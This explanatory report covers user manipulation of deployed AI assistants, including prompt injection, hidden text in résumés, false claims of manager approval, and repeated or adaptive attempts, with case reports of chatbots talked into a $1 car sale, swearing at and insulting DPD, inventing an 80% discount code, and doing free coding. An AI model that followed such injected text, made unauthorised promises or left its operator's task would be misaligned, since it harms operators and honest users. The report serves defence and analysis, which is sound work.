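# Defending deployed AI against manipulation by its own users

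## How deployed assistants work and how users manipulate them

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation, one short piece (a "token") at a time. Shops use software built on these models to answer customers and sometimes to issue refunds, teachers use it to mark essays, and recruiters use it to score job applications. Many customers, students and applicants want something that the shop, school or employer does not give out freely, such as a discount, a better grade or an interview. Some of them try to get it by manipulating the model through the text they type or upload.

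Four parties are involved in these systems. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the underlying model. The operator is the organisation that deploys an AI system and chooses what it may do. Often the operator buys a finished tool, such as a hiring screener, from a vendor that built it on a developer's model. The end user is anyone who feeds the system input from outside, honestly or not. Anthropic also uses the term "operators", while EU law uses "deployers". OpenAI uses "developers" for the companies that build on its models, which this report calls operators or vendors.

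| Party | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training, and any standing messages the developer adds | The model's general behaviour, for all operators at once |
| Vendor | Its own prompts, document parser and scoring method | How the tool turns a document into a score |
| Operator | Its own instructions and records, and the output; often not the vendor's prompts or the developer's messages | The instructions, the records within reach, the tools, and the checks around the model |
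| End user | The visible conversation, or only the final decision | The text or file they submit |

Developers train their models to rank instructions by source. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own rules first, then the instructions of the operator (the company whose product the end user is using), then the end user's requests. It gave no authority to quoted text or tool output. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) also noted that end users' goals may not match the operator's, and that the model cannot know whether there is a separate end user.

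### One message through a support assistant

Suppose a shop gives refunds within thirty days. A customer who bought a kettle five weeks ago writes in the chat window that it has stopped working and asks for a refund.

The shop's software combines that sentence with other text into one long input, which begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. *τ²-Bench (2025)*, a test suite for customer-service agents, includes a plausible example. Its first few lines tell the model that it is a customer service agent, that it must follow the policy, and that in each turn it can either send the user a message or make a tool call. The company's full policy follows.

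The software then pastes in the records, also as text: the order, the customer's account, and perhaps a page from the help centre. The customer's message follows, along with any earlier messages in the conversation.

The model produces more text from all this input. Some of that text goes to the customer's screen, and some may be a tool call, which is a line in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, such as "refund" and an order number. The operator's software reads the line, runs the function, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output ends the turn. Tool access is this ability to act through tool calls. OpenAI warned in the Model Spec that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse.

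What an assistant writes can differ from what it does, and the difference matters. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests a support agent with simulated customers in 132 policy cases and counts only an executed tool call as a decision. If the agent approves a refund in words but never calls the tool, the refund does not count as approved. The simulated customers see neither the policy nor the tool results, which is roughly true of real customers too. In deployment, a company whose assistant has promised a refund in writing may face a dispute with the customer even if no tool was called.

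A deployment can have further checks between the conversation and the records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents that work in business databases, breaks a support case into four steps: fetch the customer's record, classify the issue, search the knowledge base, and open a case. Only the last step writes to the database. Policy gates should stop requests from unknown or unverified identities before any record changes, along with unsupported credits, bulk deletions and legal promises. The main question about any real deployment is whether it has such gates and how they are implemented. Ordinary code that compares the purchase date with today's date will refuse the kettle refund every time, but a system prompt that forbids late refunds is only more text for the model to continue from, and the model may not follow it.

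The customer controls only their own messages, but they can send as many as they like and read each reply before writing the next.

### One résumé through a screener

Instead of having such a conversation, a job applicant uploads a file, usually a PDF, to software that the employer has probably bought. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions Greenhouse and Lever as commercial systems with AI-based résumé analysis. Its data came from hireEZ, another company in the business.

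A PDF stores characters and instructions for drawing them on a page. Extraction software keeps the characters and discards most of the drawing instructions. The screener pastes the resulting plain text into a prompt, below an instruction to rate the candidate against the job description, and the model produces a score or a summary. The recruiter sees the score. A recruiter who also opens the file sees the drawn page, which may not match the extracted text. Hidden text is text that the software extracts but a human reader cannot see.

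Zhang and colleagues distinguish two uses of hidden text in résumés. Instruction injection gives the model orders, such as to rate the candidate highly. Data injection only adds content, such as a list of skills or a job the applicant never held. *ResumeShield* (2026) reports from a study of production data that made-up qualifications can work more reliably than orders, because many hiring pipelines sort a résumé into structured fields (education, skills, employers) before scoring them. A false skill goes straight into the skills field, while an order has no obvious field to go into.

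Zhang and colleagues assume that the applicant has full control over the file and knows that automated screening is common, but can't see the employer's prompt or parser or send the system test queries. That seems right for most applicants. They can rehearse on a public chatbot, but it isn't the employer's screener, and they can't tell from a rejection letter whether the hidden text had any effect.

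### Why instructions and data run together

Most of what end users do to manipulate the model itself is called jailbreaking or prompt injection. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. Prompt injection is text in the material a model processes, such as a résumé or a web page, that steers it away from the operator's task. The terms overlap, and writers disagree on where one ends and the other begins. Both techniques exploit the fact that the operator's instructions and the outsider's text reach the model in the same form.

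Security engineers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and many early websites built their queries by inserting a visitor's input directly into a command. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL where the site expected a name could change the command, and sometimes read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this completely. The programmer writes the command in advance with a blank in it and passes the visitor's input separately as the value for that blank, so the database engine never interprets the input as part of the command.

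In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warns against expecting the remedy for SQL injection to work on prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no separate place for an outsider's text. One of his examples is a model that screens résumés. The recruiter's request to score a CV and an instruction hidden in that CV both reach the model as text that comes before the score. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the remedy does not transfer because software can use SQL's grammar to tell where a value begins and ends, while natural language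 has no such grammar and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers' software labels each message with its source, and they train the model to take the labels into account. But a learned tendency to respect labels is much weaker than an engine that cannot ignore them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives direct evidence of how weak it can be. The researchers trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source label a piece of text carried. The training texts were identical except for the label, so the classifiers could learn nothing about style. The researchers then ran them on an ordinary conversation about gardening. On average, the classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed,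 and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. In this test, the result depended on what the text sounded like, and the label made almost no difference.

That case study used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model well behind those on sale in late 2026, so it is evidence about the mechanism but not about how often current products fail. Still, the mechanism seems to affect whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

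*ASIDE (2025)* proposes a way to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an ordinary model gives a token the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of the data, so the rest of the network receives the two kinds of text in different forms. Models with this change separated instructions from data better than ordinary models did, but the separation was still not complete.

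Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove that ordinary models can never do it perfectly. Imagine a judge who inspects the numbers at some point inside the model and must say whether they come from the operator's text or an outsider's. If both are equally likely, the best possible judge errs with probability

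P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the judge is wrong one time in twenty, and only at 1 do the errors vanish. For bare embeddings some overlap is certain, since "refund" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network each word's numbers also reflect its surroundings, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Since the decisions come out of those deeper layers, the theorem is less sweeping than its title. A further step, that no finite training can certify a model's behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same request, looks sound to the extent that it rules out a guarantee. It does not rule out good odds.

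Pant and colleagues show that it is out of reach to guarantee that two inputs with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusals and tools. Even that guarantee would not be enough to protect a shop from a customer who lies about the date of purchase, because the lie changes the meaning of the input. Separating instructions from data has a similar limit. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), false data can corrupt what an agent does, for example through the arguments of a tool call, even if the agent follows no outside instruction. Perfect separation would therefore stop the hidden instruction in the résumé but not the hidden list of skills.

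David C proposes treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than as code injection. In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges leads into using them on their behalf. The kettle buyer cannot issue refunds, but the assistant can, so a customer who talks it into one is using the shop's authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so operators can only make an attack less likely or less harmful, chiefly by limiting what the system can do. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, a prediction he bases on how models work rather than on any count of attacks. Pant and colleagues' theorem is consistent with his remedy of limiting the system's abilities, since it exempts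 systems in which a mechanism outside the model authorises the tools.

### Error, manipulation and missing checks

Press reports about chatbots that went wrong tend to mix three kinds of event, and the kettle shop can supply an example of each.

- **Error.** An honest customer asks how long the return period is, and the assistant answers ninety days. Nobody tried to mislead it.
- **Manipulation.** A customer who knows that the thirty days are over claims, falsely, that a manager has already agreed to an exception, and keeps at it until the assistant issues the refund.
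- **Missing check.** A customer mistypes an order number, and the shop's order system returns a stranger's name and address, because no one programmed it to compare the order with the account that is logged in. A plain web form on top of the same system would have leaked the same record.

Errors, missing checks and manipulation call for different repairs and are evidence for different things. Only manipulation tests the user's skill against the model. An error is not evidence of how skilful users are. A missing check shows that the operator secured its system badly, but the same flaw could have existed before anyone added a language model.

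Real cases often combine manipulation with a missing security check. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's warning to small businesses, describes chat tools that sent email in the company's name without properly checking who had asked. An instruction typed into the chat then shaped what the email contained. A proper identity check would have blocked that route whatever the model wrote. It can also be hard to tell whether a user intends to deceive. A customer who says that a manager approved a refund may be lying or may have misunderstood a phone call, and the transcript reads the same either way.

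It is an empirical question whether the people who gain by manipulating these systems are better at attacking them than operators are at securing them. Customer service, grading and hiring are useful to compare because they give users such different opportunities to manipulate the system. A customer can argue with the assistant for an hour, watch what works, and perhaps reach a tool that moves money. Students see their grades, so over a term they may learn something about what the grader rewards. A job applicant sends one file to a system they have never seen and may hear nothing back.

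## Why attacking can cost less than defending

The view that users outmatch operators combines three claims: that manipulation takes users little effort, that operators are poorly prepared, and that serious loss follows. Each could be true without the others. A shop with no defences may lose almost nothing, because few customers lie to it and any who do can gain at most a free kettle, while a bank with good defences may lose a great deal to a single successful attempt. A transcript of a customer talking a chatbot into a discount is evidence that manipulation can take little effort, but only weak evidence about how other operators have prepared. It is evidence of loss only if the company honoured the discount.

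### Repeated attempts

A customer who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. With p at 0.5%, a single attempt almost always fails. Fifteen attempts succeed about 7% of the time, and 200 attempts about 63% of the time. An assistant that resists 99.5% of attempts will therefore probably give way to someone with an afternoon to spare.

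That calculation uses one value of p for every target and every attempt, but in practice p varies. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to jailbreak models. The formula held for each individual problem or prompt, but the average success rate across many of them rose much more slowly. Suppose attempts never succeed against the assistants at nine shops out of ten, and succeed 5% of the time against the assistant at the tenth. The average success rate is again 0.5%, but 200 attempts at every shop will succeed at only one shop in ten.

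In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, an automated attacker planted instructions in material that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 would read. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about 67% of the scenarios. It did so in 13 of the 40, about a third, because the successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios. A low average is therefore little reassurance to an operator, whose own deployment may be one of the weak ones.

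Attackers do better when they can learn from earlier attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that three leading models of early 2026 lost 0 to 1% of contests when only the first round counted, and 7.9 to 16.8% when the attacker had 15 rounds. Repetition alone could explain much of that rise, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each give a 14% chance of at least one success. A smaller experiment by the same researchers separated learning from repetition by allowing every attacker 15 attempts per contest. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none of 36.

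Adapting helped less in other tests. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker that adapted over ten turns did no better than ten independent repetitions of its first turn. *APort Vault* (2026) covers attempts to make a payment agent send money it should not. Extra turns raised the success of one family of attacks, built on forged receipts, from 1 in 2,184 to 112 in 2,183, but made little difference to the rest. False claims of authority, like the kettle buyer's when citing a manager, worked in 13 of 17,666 multi-turn attempts. Persistence seems to help mainly users who have already found the right kind of trick, and others can skip that search if those users share what works.

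### When an attempt pays and when a control pays

For a user who cares only about the prize, an attempt is worth making when

p × G > c

where G is the value of the prize and c is the cost of the attempt. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies the same condition to online crime. He insists that the attacker must average the gain over all attempts, including the failures, and that the cost is never quite zero.

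Suppose the kettle cost $40. At a success rate of 0.5%, each attempt is worth 20 cents on average. A customer who values their time at $15 an hour and takes a minute to write each message spends 25 cents' worth of time per attempt, more than the attempt is worth. Sending two hundred messages would take three hours and twenty minutes, for a 63% chance of $40. At a success rate of 5%, each message is worth $2, eight times the value of the time spent writing it. A customer may also accept a loss on the first few messages if the replies make later ones more likely to work.

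Automation lowers the cost of an attack more than it raises the chance of success. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025), a study of AI tools that repair software in response to bug reports, generating a hostile report cost about $0.0003. At that price, an attacker seeking a $40 refund would profit even if only one attempt in 100,000 succeeded. Job applicants can make a similar saving by reusing a résumé. If adding hidden text takes five minutes and the same file goes to 100 employers, the cost is about a cent per application. For someone who values an interview at $200, the text is worth adding if it wins one extra interview in 16,000 applications, although its value falls as more applicants do the same.

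All these sums leave out punishment. If each attempt carries a probability q of detection, and detection costs the user F, the condition becomes

p × G > c + q × F

If a customer has a 1% chance per message of losing a store account worth $100 to them, each message adds $1 to their expected cost, compared with an expected gain of 20 cents. A student may instead risk failing a course.

The operator gains from a control when the loss it prevents exceeds its price plus the cost of its false alarms. Suppose the kettle shop handles 100,000 chats a month, and 1,000 of them are attempts to get an undeserved refund. If 0.5% of the attempts succeed, the shop loses five kettles, or $200. A filter that costs $500 a month and stops 80% of the successful attempts saves $160. If the filter has a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags 495 honest chats, which cost another $1,980 in staff time at $4 each,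 so the shop is right not to buy it.

Then somebody posts a method that works 20% of the time. The same 1,000 attempts now cost the shop $8,000 a month, and the filter would save $6,400 of that at a cost of $2,480. The assistant hasn't changed, but the shop loses money until it notices.

An operator with thin defences may therefore be spending sensibly. A standard model of security spending, by the accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, implies that a firm should generally spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on protection, according to a summary from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007). The right fraction depends on how quickly extra spending reduces the risk, which few operators of AI assistants can know yet.

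Attackers and defenders each have to weigh their costs against their own stakes, so it settles little that the defender pays more per attempt. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, checking a report cost $0.001 to $0.003, several times the cost of writing a hostile one, and having the AI tool work on a report cost $0.87. The paper concludes that this imbalance structurally favours attackers. But the best check caught 47% of hostile reports for about $0.0027 per report checked, which saves roughly 41 cents of repair work for each hostile report received. Leaving false alarms aside, the check pays for itself once about one report in 150 is hostile, even before counting the damage from insecure code. The 53% of hostile reports it missed are a more serious problem than its cost.

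Cheap attempts need not add up to serious loss. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many are easy to attack, because mass attacks must make money on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley adds that criminals must find profitable victims among strangers and then turn access into money, which is hard when banks can reverse most transfers.

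These two obstacles protect operators much less from their own users. A customer already knows which shop to approach, and a refund is already money, while a better grade doesn't need to be converted into it. However, most customers want only a single small refund, so large losses require either a bigger target, such as control of someone else's account, or a method that many users copy. Some people also attack chatbots for amusement and are satisfied with a screenshot, so a policy of reversing payments won't deter them.

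### Who bears the loss

So far the shop has paid for its own mistakes, but in many deployments someone else pays. Security economists have long considered this a main cause of weak security. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the field's founding paper, argues that insecurity comes at least as much from misplaced incentives as from technical failure.

Anderson's leading example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, and they suffered much less fraud. As a general rule, Anderson expects trouble wherever the party able to protect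 a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails.

Companies that deploy AI have more reason to prevent losses they bear themselves than losses that fall on others. A shop that wrongly refunds a $40 kettle loses the money itself, so it has a reason to check its refund figures. If an assistant gives a stranger access to a customer's account, most of the harm falls on the account's owner. Suppose this happens ten times a month, and each case costs the owner $500 and the operator $20 in support time. A control that costs $2,000 a month and stops all ten cases would prevent $5,200 in losses, but only $200 of that is the operator's, so an operator that considers only its own finances will not buy it. Legal rules can shift some of the owners' losses to the operator.

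Hiring and grading are harder cases because the people harmed may never know. When hidden text gets one applicant the last interview slot, an honest applicant receives an ordinary rejection. The employer may get a slightly worse hire and blame chance. The screener's vendor loses nothing unless the employer finds out. Students who did their own work are in a similar position if the teacher grades on a curve.

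The vendor's customers also have trouble judging what they buy. Anderson borrows an argument from the economist George Akerlof about used cars. If good cars are worth $3,000 and bad ones $1,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart, buyers will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000. An employer that cannot see a screener's prompts or parser is in the buyer's position. It has little reason to pay extra for robustness it cannot check, so vendors have little reason to invest in it. Independent evaluation is the usual remedy, but Anderson found that when vendors choose and pay the evaluator, they look for the most lenient one.

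### One model behind many operators

Many companies build their assistants on the same few models, so a user who finds a way round one assistant may have found a way round others. Jain and colleagues tested this by replaying sequences of inputs that had already succeeded. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against the other two models. Those found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The rate between real companies using the same model is probably below 67%, because their instructions, records and tools differ, whereas the replays kept the task unchanged.

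Models from different developers may share weaknesses, so switching developers may bring less independence than a customer expects. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. The average was 5.4 for eight models from five developers, and it fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on the outputs of one common "teacher", the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers commonly improve a cheaper model by training it on another model's outputs. The attacks came from algorithms with access to the models' internals, which no customer has, so the result is about how weaknesses spread, not what customers can do with them.

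One person can make 200 attempts to find a method and then share it with a thousand others, who can use it on their first attempt. Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of targets adds little to its cost, but he points out that such attacks are very visible. A trick that thousands of customers use turns up in many operators' logs, and the developer can train the model against it once for everybody.

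Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are also less worried than most about a single algorithm making all the decisions in a field such as hiring or lending. One objection they discuss is systemic exclusion, where the same person is rejected everywhere, but they doubt that monoculture makes this more likely. Their argument gives only limited reassurance here, because a trick that fools every screener is a different problem from an applicant whom every employer wrongly rejects.

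### What the operator controls

Anderson also offers a statistical reason why attack is easier than defence. In his example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds thousands, but probably not the attacker's bug. Anderson puts the chance that the defender has found it at 10%, but his own assumptions give 1%, which strengthens his point. Fixing flaws also takes more work than finding them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) says that proving a system can be attacked is often an academic research problem, while making it robust can take industrial effort. The paper suggests that this tilts published research towards attacks.

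Anderson suggests that defenders can overcome this disadvantage if one fix removes a whole class of bugs, or if the designer makes the security-critical part small enough to check completely. He doubted that platform companies would choose the small design, because it made work harder for the programmers they wanted to attract. A shop is freer to choose it, and a date check in ordinary code is small enough to test completely.

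The operator's largest advantage is deciding what the assistant may do. In one configuration in *APort Vault*, however, the operator's instructions helped the attacker more than any skill at arguing. The system prompt told the model to call the payment tool, and about half of the multi-turn attempts produced a transfer on the first turn, without any persuasion.

The operator also sees every attempt, including the failures. If each message from a manipulative customer has a 2% chance of triggering a block, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 98% chance of at least one block in 200 messages. With a 0.5% chance of success per message, the customer gets the refund before being blocked only about one time in five. Anthropic notes about its own tests that real attackers seldom get so many tries, because repetition raises the chance of detection. Access to earlier attempts also helps the model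 resist new ones. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model could not see earlier attempts, and 17 of 54 when it could. A chat tool loses this advantage if its memory is cleared whenever the customer opens a new window.

A shop can usually tie a conversation to an account and an order, so it can limit attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, five attempts have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once. But blocking an account does little if the customer can open another in a minute, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity.

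Finally, the operator can change the rules at any time. It can require the kettle back before it pays, or hold large refunds for a day. Changing the wording of the model's instructions can also help. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling models to prefer the main task over later text that contradicted it, and successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 contests to 70. In two scenarios that relied on invented authority, they fell from 23 in 90 to none. The paragraph made no difference in a scenario about keeping a password secret.

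An employer that screens résumés has fewer of these advantages. It can decide how much weight to give the score, but each applicant sends only one file, so the employer can't watch for repeated failed attempts. The vendor processes files for many employers and can more easily spot hidden text that recurs across them.

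## Case reports: chatbots talked into promises and free work

In the cases below, users set out to manipulate several companies' chatbots, which could talk but had little power to act. Most of the cases became public because someone posted screenshots, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

| Date and operator | What users sought | What the chatbot did | Operator's known loss | Evidence |
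|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville | Amusement, code, absurd prices | Wrote code; agreed to sell an SUV for $1 | Ridicule; a chatbot offline | Screenshots; vendor's logs, which a reporter partly checked |
| January 2024, DPD | Answers, then amusement | Swore; insulted DPD | Ridicule; AI part of the chat offline | Screenshots; company statement |
| February 2026, small UK business | A discount | Made up a code for 80% off | A cancelled order | One Reddit post by the owner |
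| April 2026, Amazon | Free code and recipes | Supplied them | Computing costs, amount unknown | Reporters repeated it |
| March to June 2026, Chipotle | Free code | Disputed | Computing costs, if true | Company denial; later press report |
| April 2026, McDonald's | Free code | Allegedly wrote it | None known | Reposts only |

### A car for one dollar

Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, had a sales chatbot on its website that ran on ChatGPT. Fullpath supplied the chatbot, and its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used the company's chatbots. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) traces the incident to Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars on the site. He noticed the ChatGPT label and asked for some computer code to see how general the chatbot was, and it wrote the code. White posted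 screenshots, someone else copied them to X, and other people began competing to get stranger results.

Chris Bakke got the chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe SUV for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. His post drew more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One. Another user posed as a manager at the dealership and got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax cut from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a weekend at a resort, The Decoder reported. The second deal is arguably more worrying, because a 7% discount looks like ordinary haggling, while any salesperson would notice a one-dollar Tahoe.

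The dealership did not honour the one-dollar offer, Futurism reported. Fullpath had already received an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and it shut the chatbot down on that dealer's site. In a statement printed in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted more than 3,000 attempts over the weekend and claimed to have "thwarted every attempt". That can't be true if the screenshots are genuine. Fullpath may have meant only attempts to extract the dealership's data, since it said in the same sentence that the chatbot never shared any. Horwitz conceded to Business Insider that anyone who wants a chatbot to do silly tricks can get it to do them, but said that the failures far outnumbered the successes and that some users "were at it for hours". Business Insider's reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had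 often refused silly requests.

Other reporters then tried the trick. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian got only refusals when it asked about subjects other than cars, and it told readers that it could not prove the screenshots were real. Its reporter also tried to buy an electric Blazer for a dollar from a second dealer's Fullpath chatbot, which refused. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes similar failed attempts at other dealers. By then Fullpath had issued an update that identified and banned pranksters, so the failed attempts are weak evidence of how easy the trick was on the Saturday it began. They do show how quickly such a trick can stop working when one vendor can change the software for every dealer at once.

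### A delivery company's chatbot insults the company

A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, found its support chatbot useless for answering queries and started asking it for other things. It swore at him, wrote a poem about how bad the company was and called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one post about it was viewed 800,000 times in 24 hours. DPD confirmed the episode and said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It said it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat, which had worked successfully for a number of years.

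The company's statement makes this one of the best-confirmed cases, but it is weak evidence of users' skill, because Beauchamp mostly just asked. In a reply that Fortune (2024) reproduced, the chatbot promised to be as helpful as possible, "even if it means swearing". Whatever the update changed, testers could probably have exposed the problem with a few rude requests before release. Beauchamp had nothing to gain beyond a story to tell. Customers could still reach DPD's human staff by telephone or WhatsApp while the AI part was off.

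### Eighty per cent off

In the UK discount case, the user wanted money. The case rests entirely on a small-business owner's post on Reddit's forum for UK legal advice, dated 6 February 2026. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* and dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* both retell that post without adding an independent source. The owner is anonymous, and the customer's account is missing.

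According to the owner, the chatbot was meant to answer questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., and it had done so for more than six months without trouble. Then a customer spent an hour chatting with it. The customer got it to demonstrate its arithmetic, turned the conversation to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed. The chatbot produced a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

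The discount code was made up, and the website's checkout rejected it. The customer placed an order for more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit, and put the code in the comments box with a request for the discount. When the owner wrote to cancel, the customer threatened to sue. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. dev.ua opens its article by saying that the customer "scored" £8,000 worth of goods, which contradicts the owner's account in the same article.

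If £8,000 was the full price, the discount was worth £6,400. Someone who values an hour at £15 would come out ahead if one such conversation in 400 paid off, so the effort was rational. It failed because the chatbot could not create codes that worked at the checkout. The customer needed a person to honour the code, and that person declined. If the chatbot had been able to create working codes, the sale might have gone through overnight with nobody watching. Hinojosa argues that such promises should bind the business, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian tribunal did hold the airline liable for incorrect information its chatbot gave an honest customer.

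### Free computing

Other users want free use of the model behind the chatbot. A support chatbot built on a general-purpose model can often write code, translate or plan a dinner, and the operator pays for each answer. The trade publication CIO.com described the practice in April 2026 in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*. Social media was full of supposed examples, and the one with the best evidence involved Amazon's customer-service chatbot. Visitors had got it to write a short program and give a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO.com got similar results.

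Operators usually pay by the token. Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted in the article, estimates that an ordinary question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens and a request for code more than 2,000, so a coding session costs about ten times as much. Suppose the kettle shop pays $10 per million tokens (an invented price) and handles 100,000 chats a month at 250 tokens each, for a monthly bill of $250. If 5% of those chats become coding requests ten times as long, they use about a third of all tokens and raise the bill by 45%, to about $362.

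That is a large percentage of a small sum, but a company with a hundred times the traffic would pay an extra $11,000 a month and would want to know why. Kale warns that the cause may be hard to find, because the billing system records these exchanges as ordinary customer conversations. The 5% is Kale's guess at what could happen, and nobody in the article reports having measured it. The tenfold figure is probably too high as well, since the system prompt and policy sent with every message also cost money.

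The specialists CIO.com interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother with a shop's chatbot when ChatGPT has free accounts. Kale replied that free accounts soon hit their usage limits, while many support chatbots have no limits and run on more capable models. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner pointed out that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models, so a few thousand coding questions may add nothing to the bill. A column published the next day, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggested that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers.

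For a small operator that pays by the token and sets no limits, an attacker who sends expensive requests in bulk to run up the bill, known as a "denial of wallet" attack, is a worse threat than a curious visitor. St-Maurice's other worry seems better founded than the one about cost. When a chatbot writes code for strangers, they learn that it runs on a general-purpose model with few restrictions, and they may wonder what else it will do. At Watsonville, the one-dollar car incident came after White's request for code.

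### Screenshots as evidence

The most-shared example of a chatbot coding for free in spring 2026 was a screenshot that appeared to show Pepper, the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, writing code. CIO.com wrote to the apparent original poster and got no reply. A Chipotle spokesperson told CIO.com that someone had faked the image in Photoshop, and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. She did not respond when asked what Pepper did use or why the company thought the image was fake.

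On that evidence the claim looked doubtful. In June, however, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that developers had been getting code out of Pepper since March. One had worked out how the website communicated with the chatbot, another had used this to connect Pepper to a coding tool, under the name ChipotlAI Max, and Chipotle had then changed the product to stop it. The April screenshot may still be fake, but Chipotle's statement that Pepper could not write code is hard to reconcile with the June report. Gizmodo's account seems more likely, because a working connection is harder to fake than a picture and a company has little reason to block something that never happened. The account would be stronger if Gizmodo had tried the connection itself or quoted Chipotle on the change.

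Even then, the loss was probably slight. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed, thought Chipotle's costs were not meaningfully affected. A lawyer compared the coders to people who take too many free cheese samples. Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in the developer's public invitation to do the same to other companies' chatbots.

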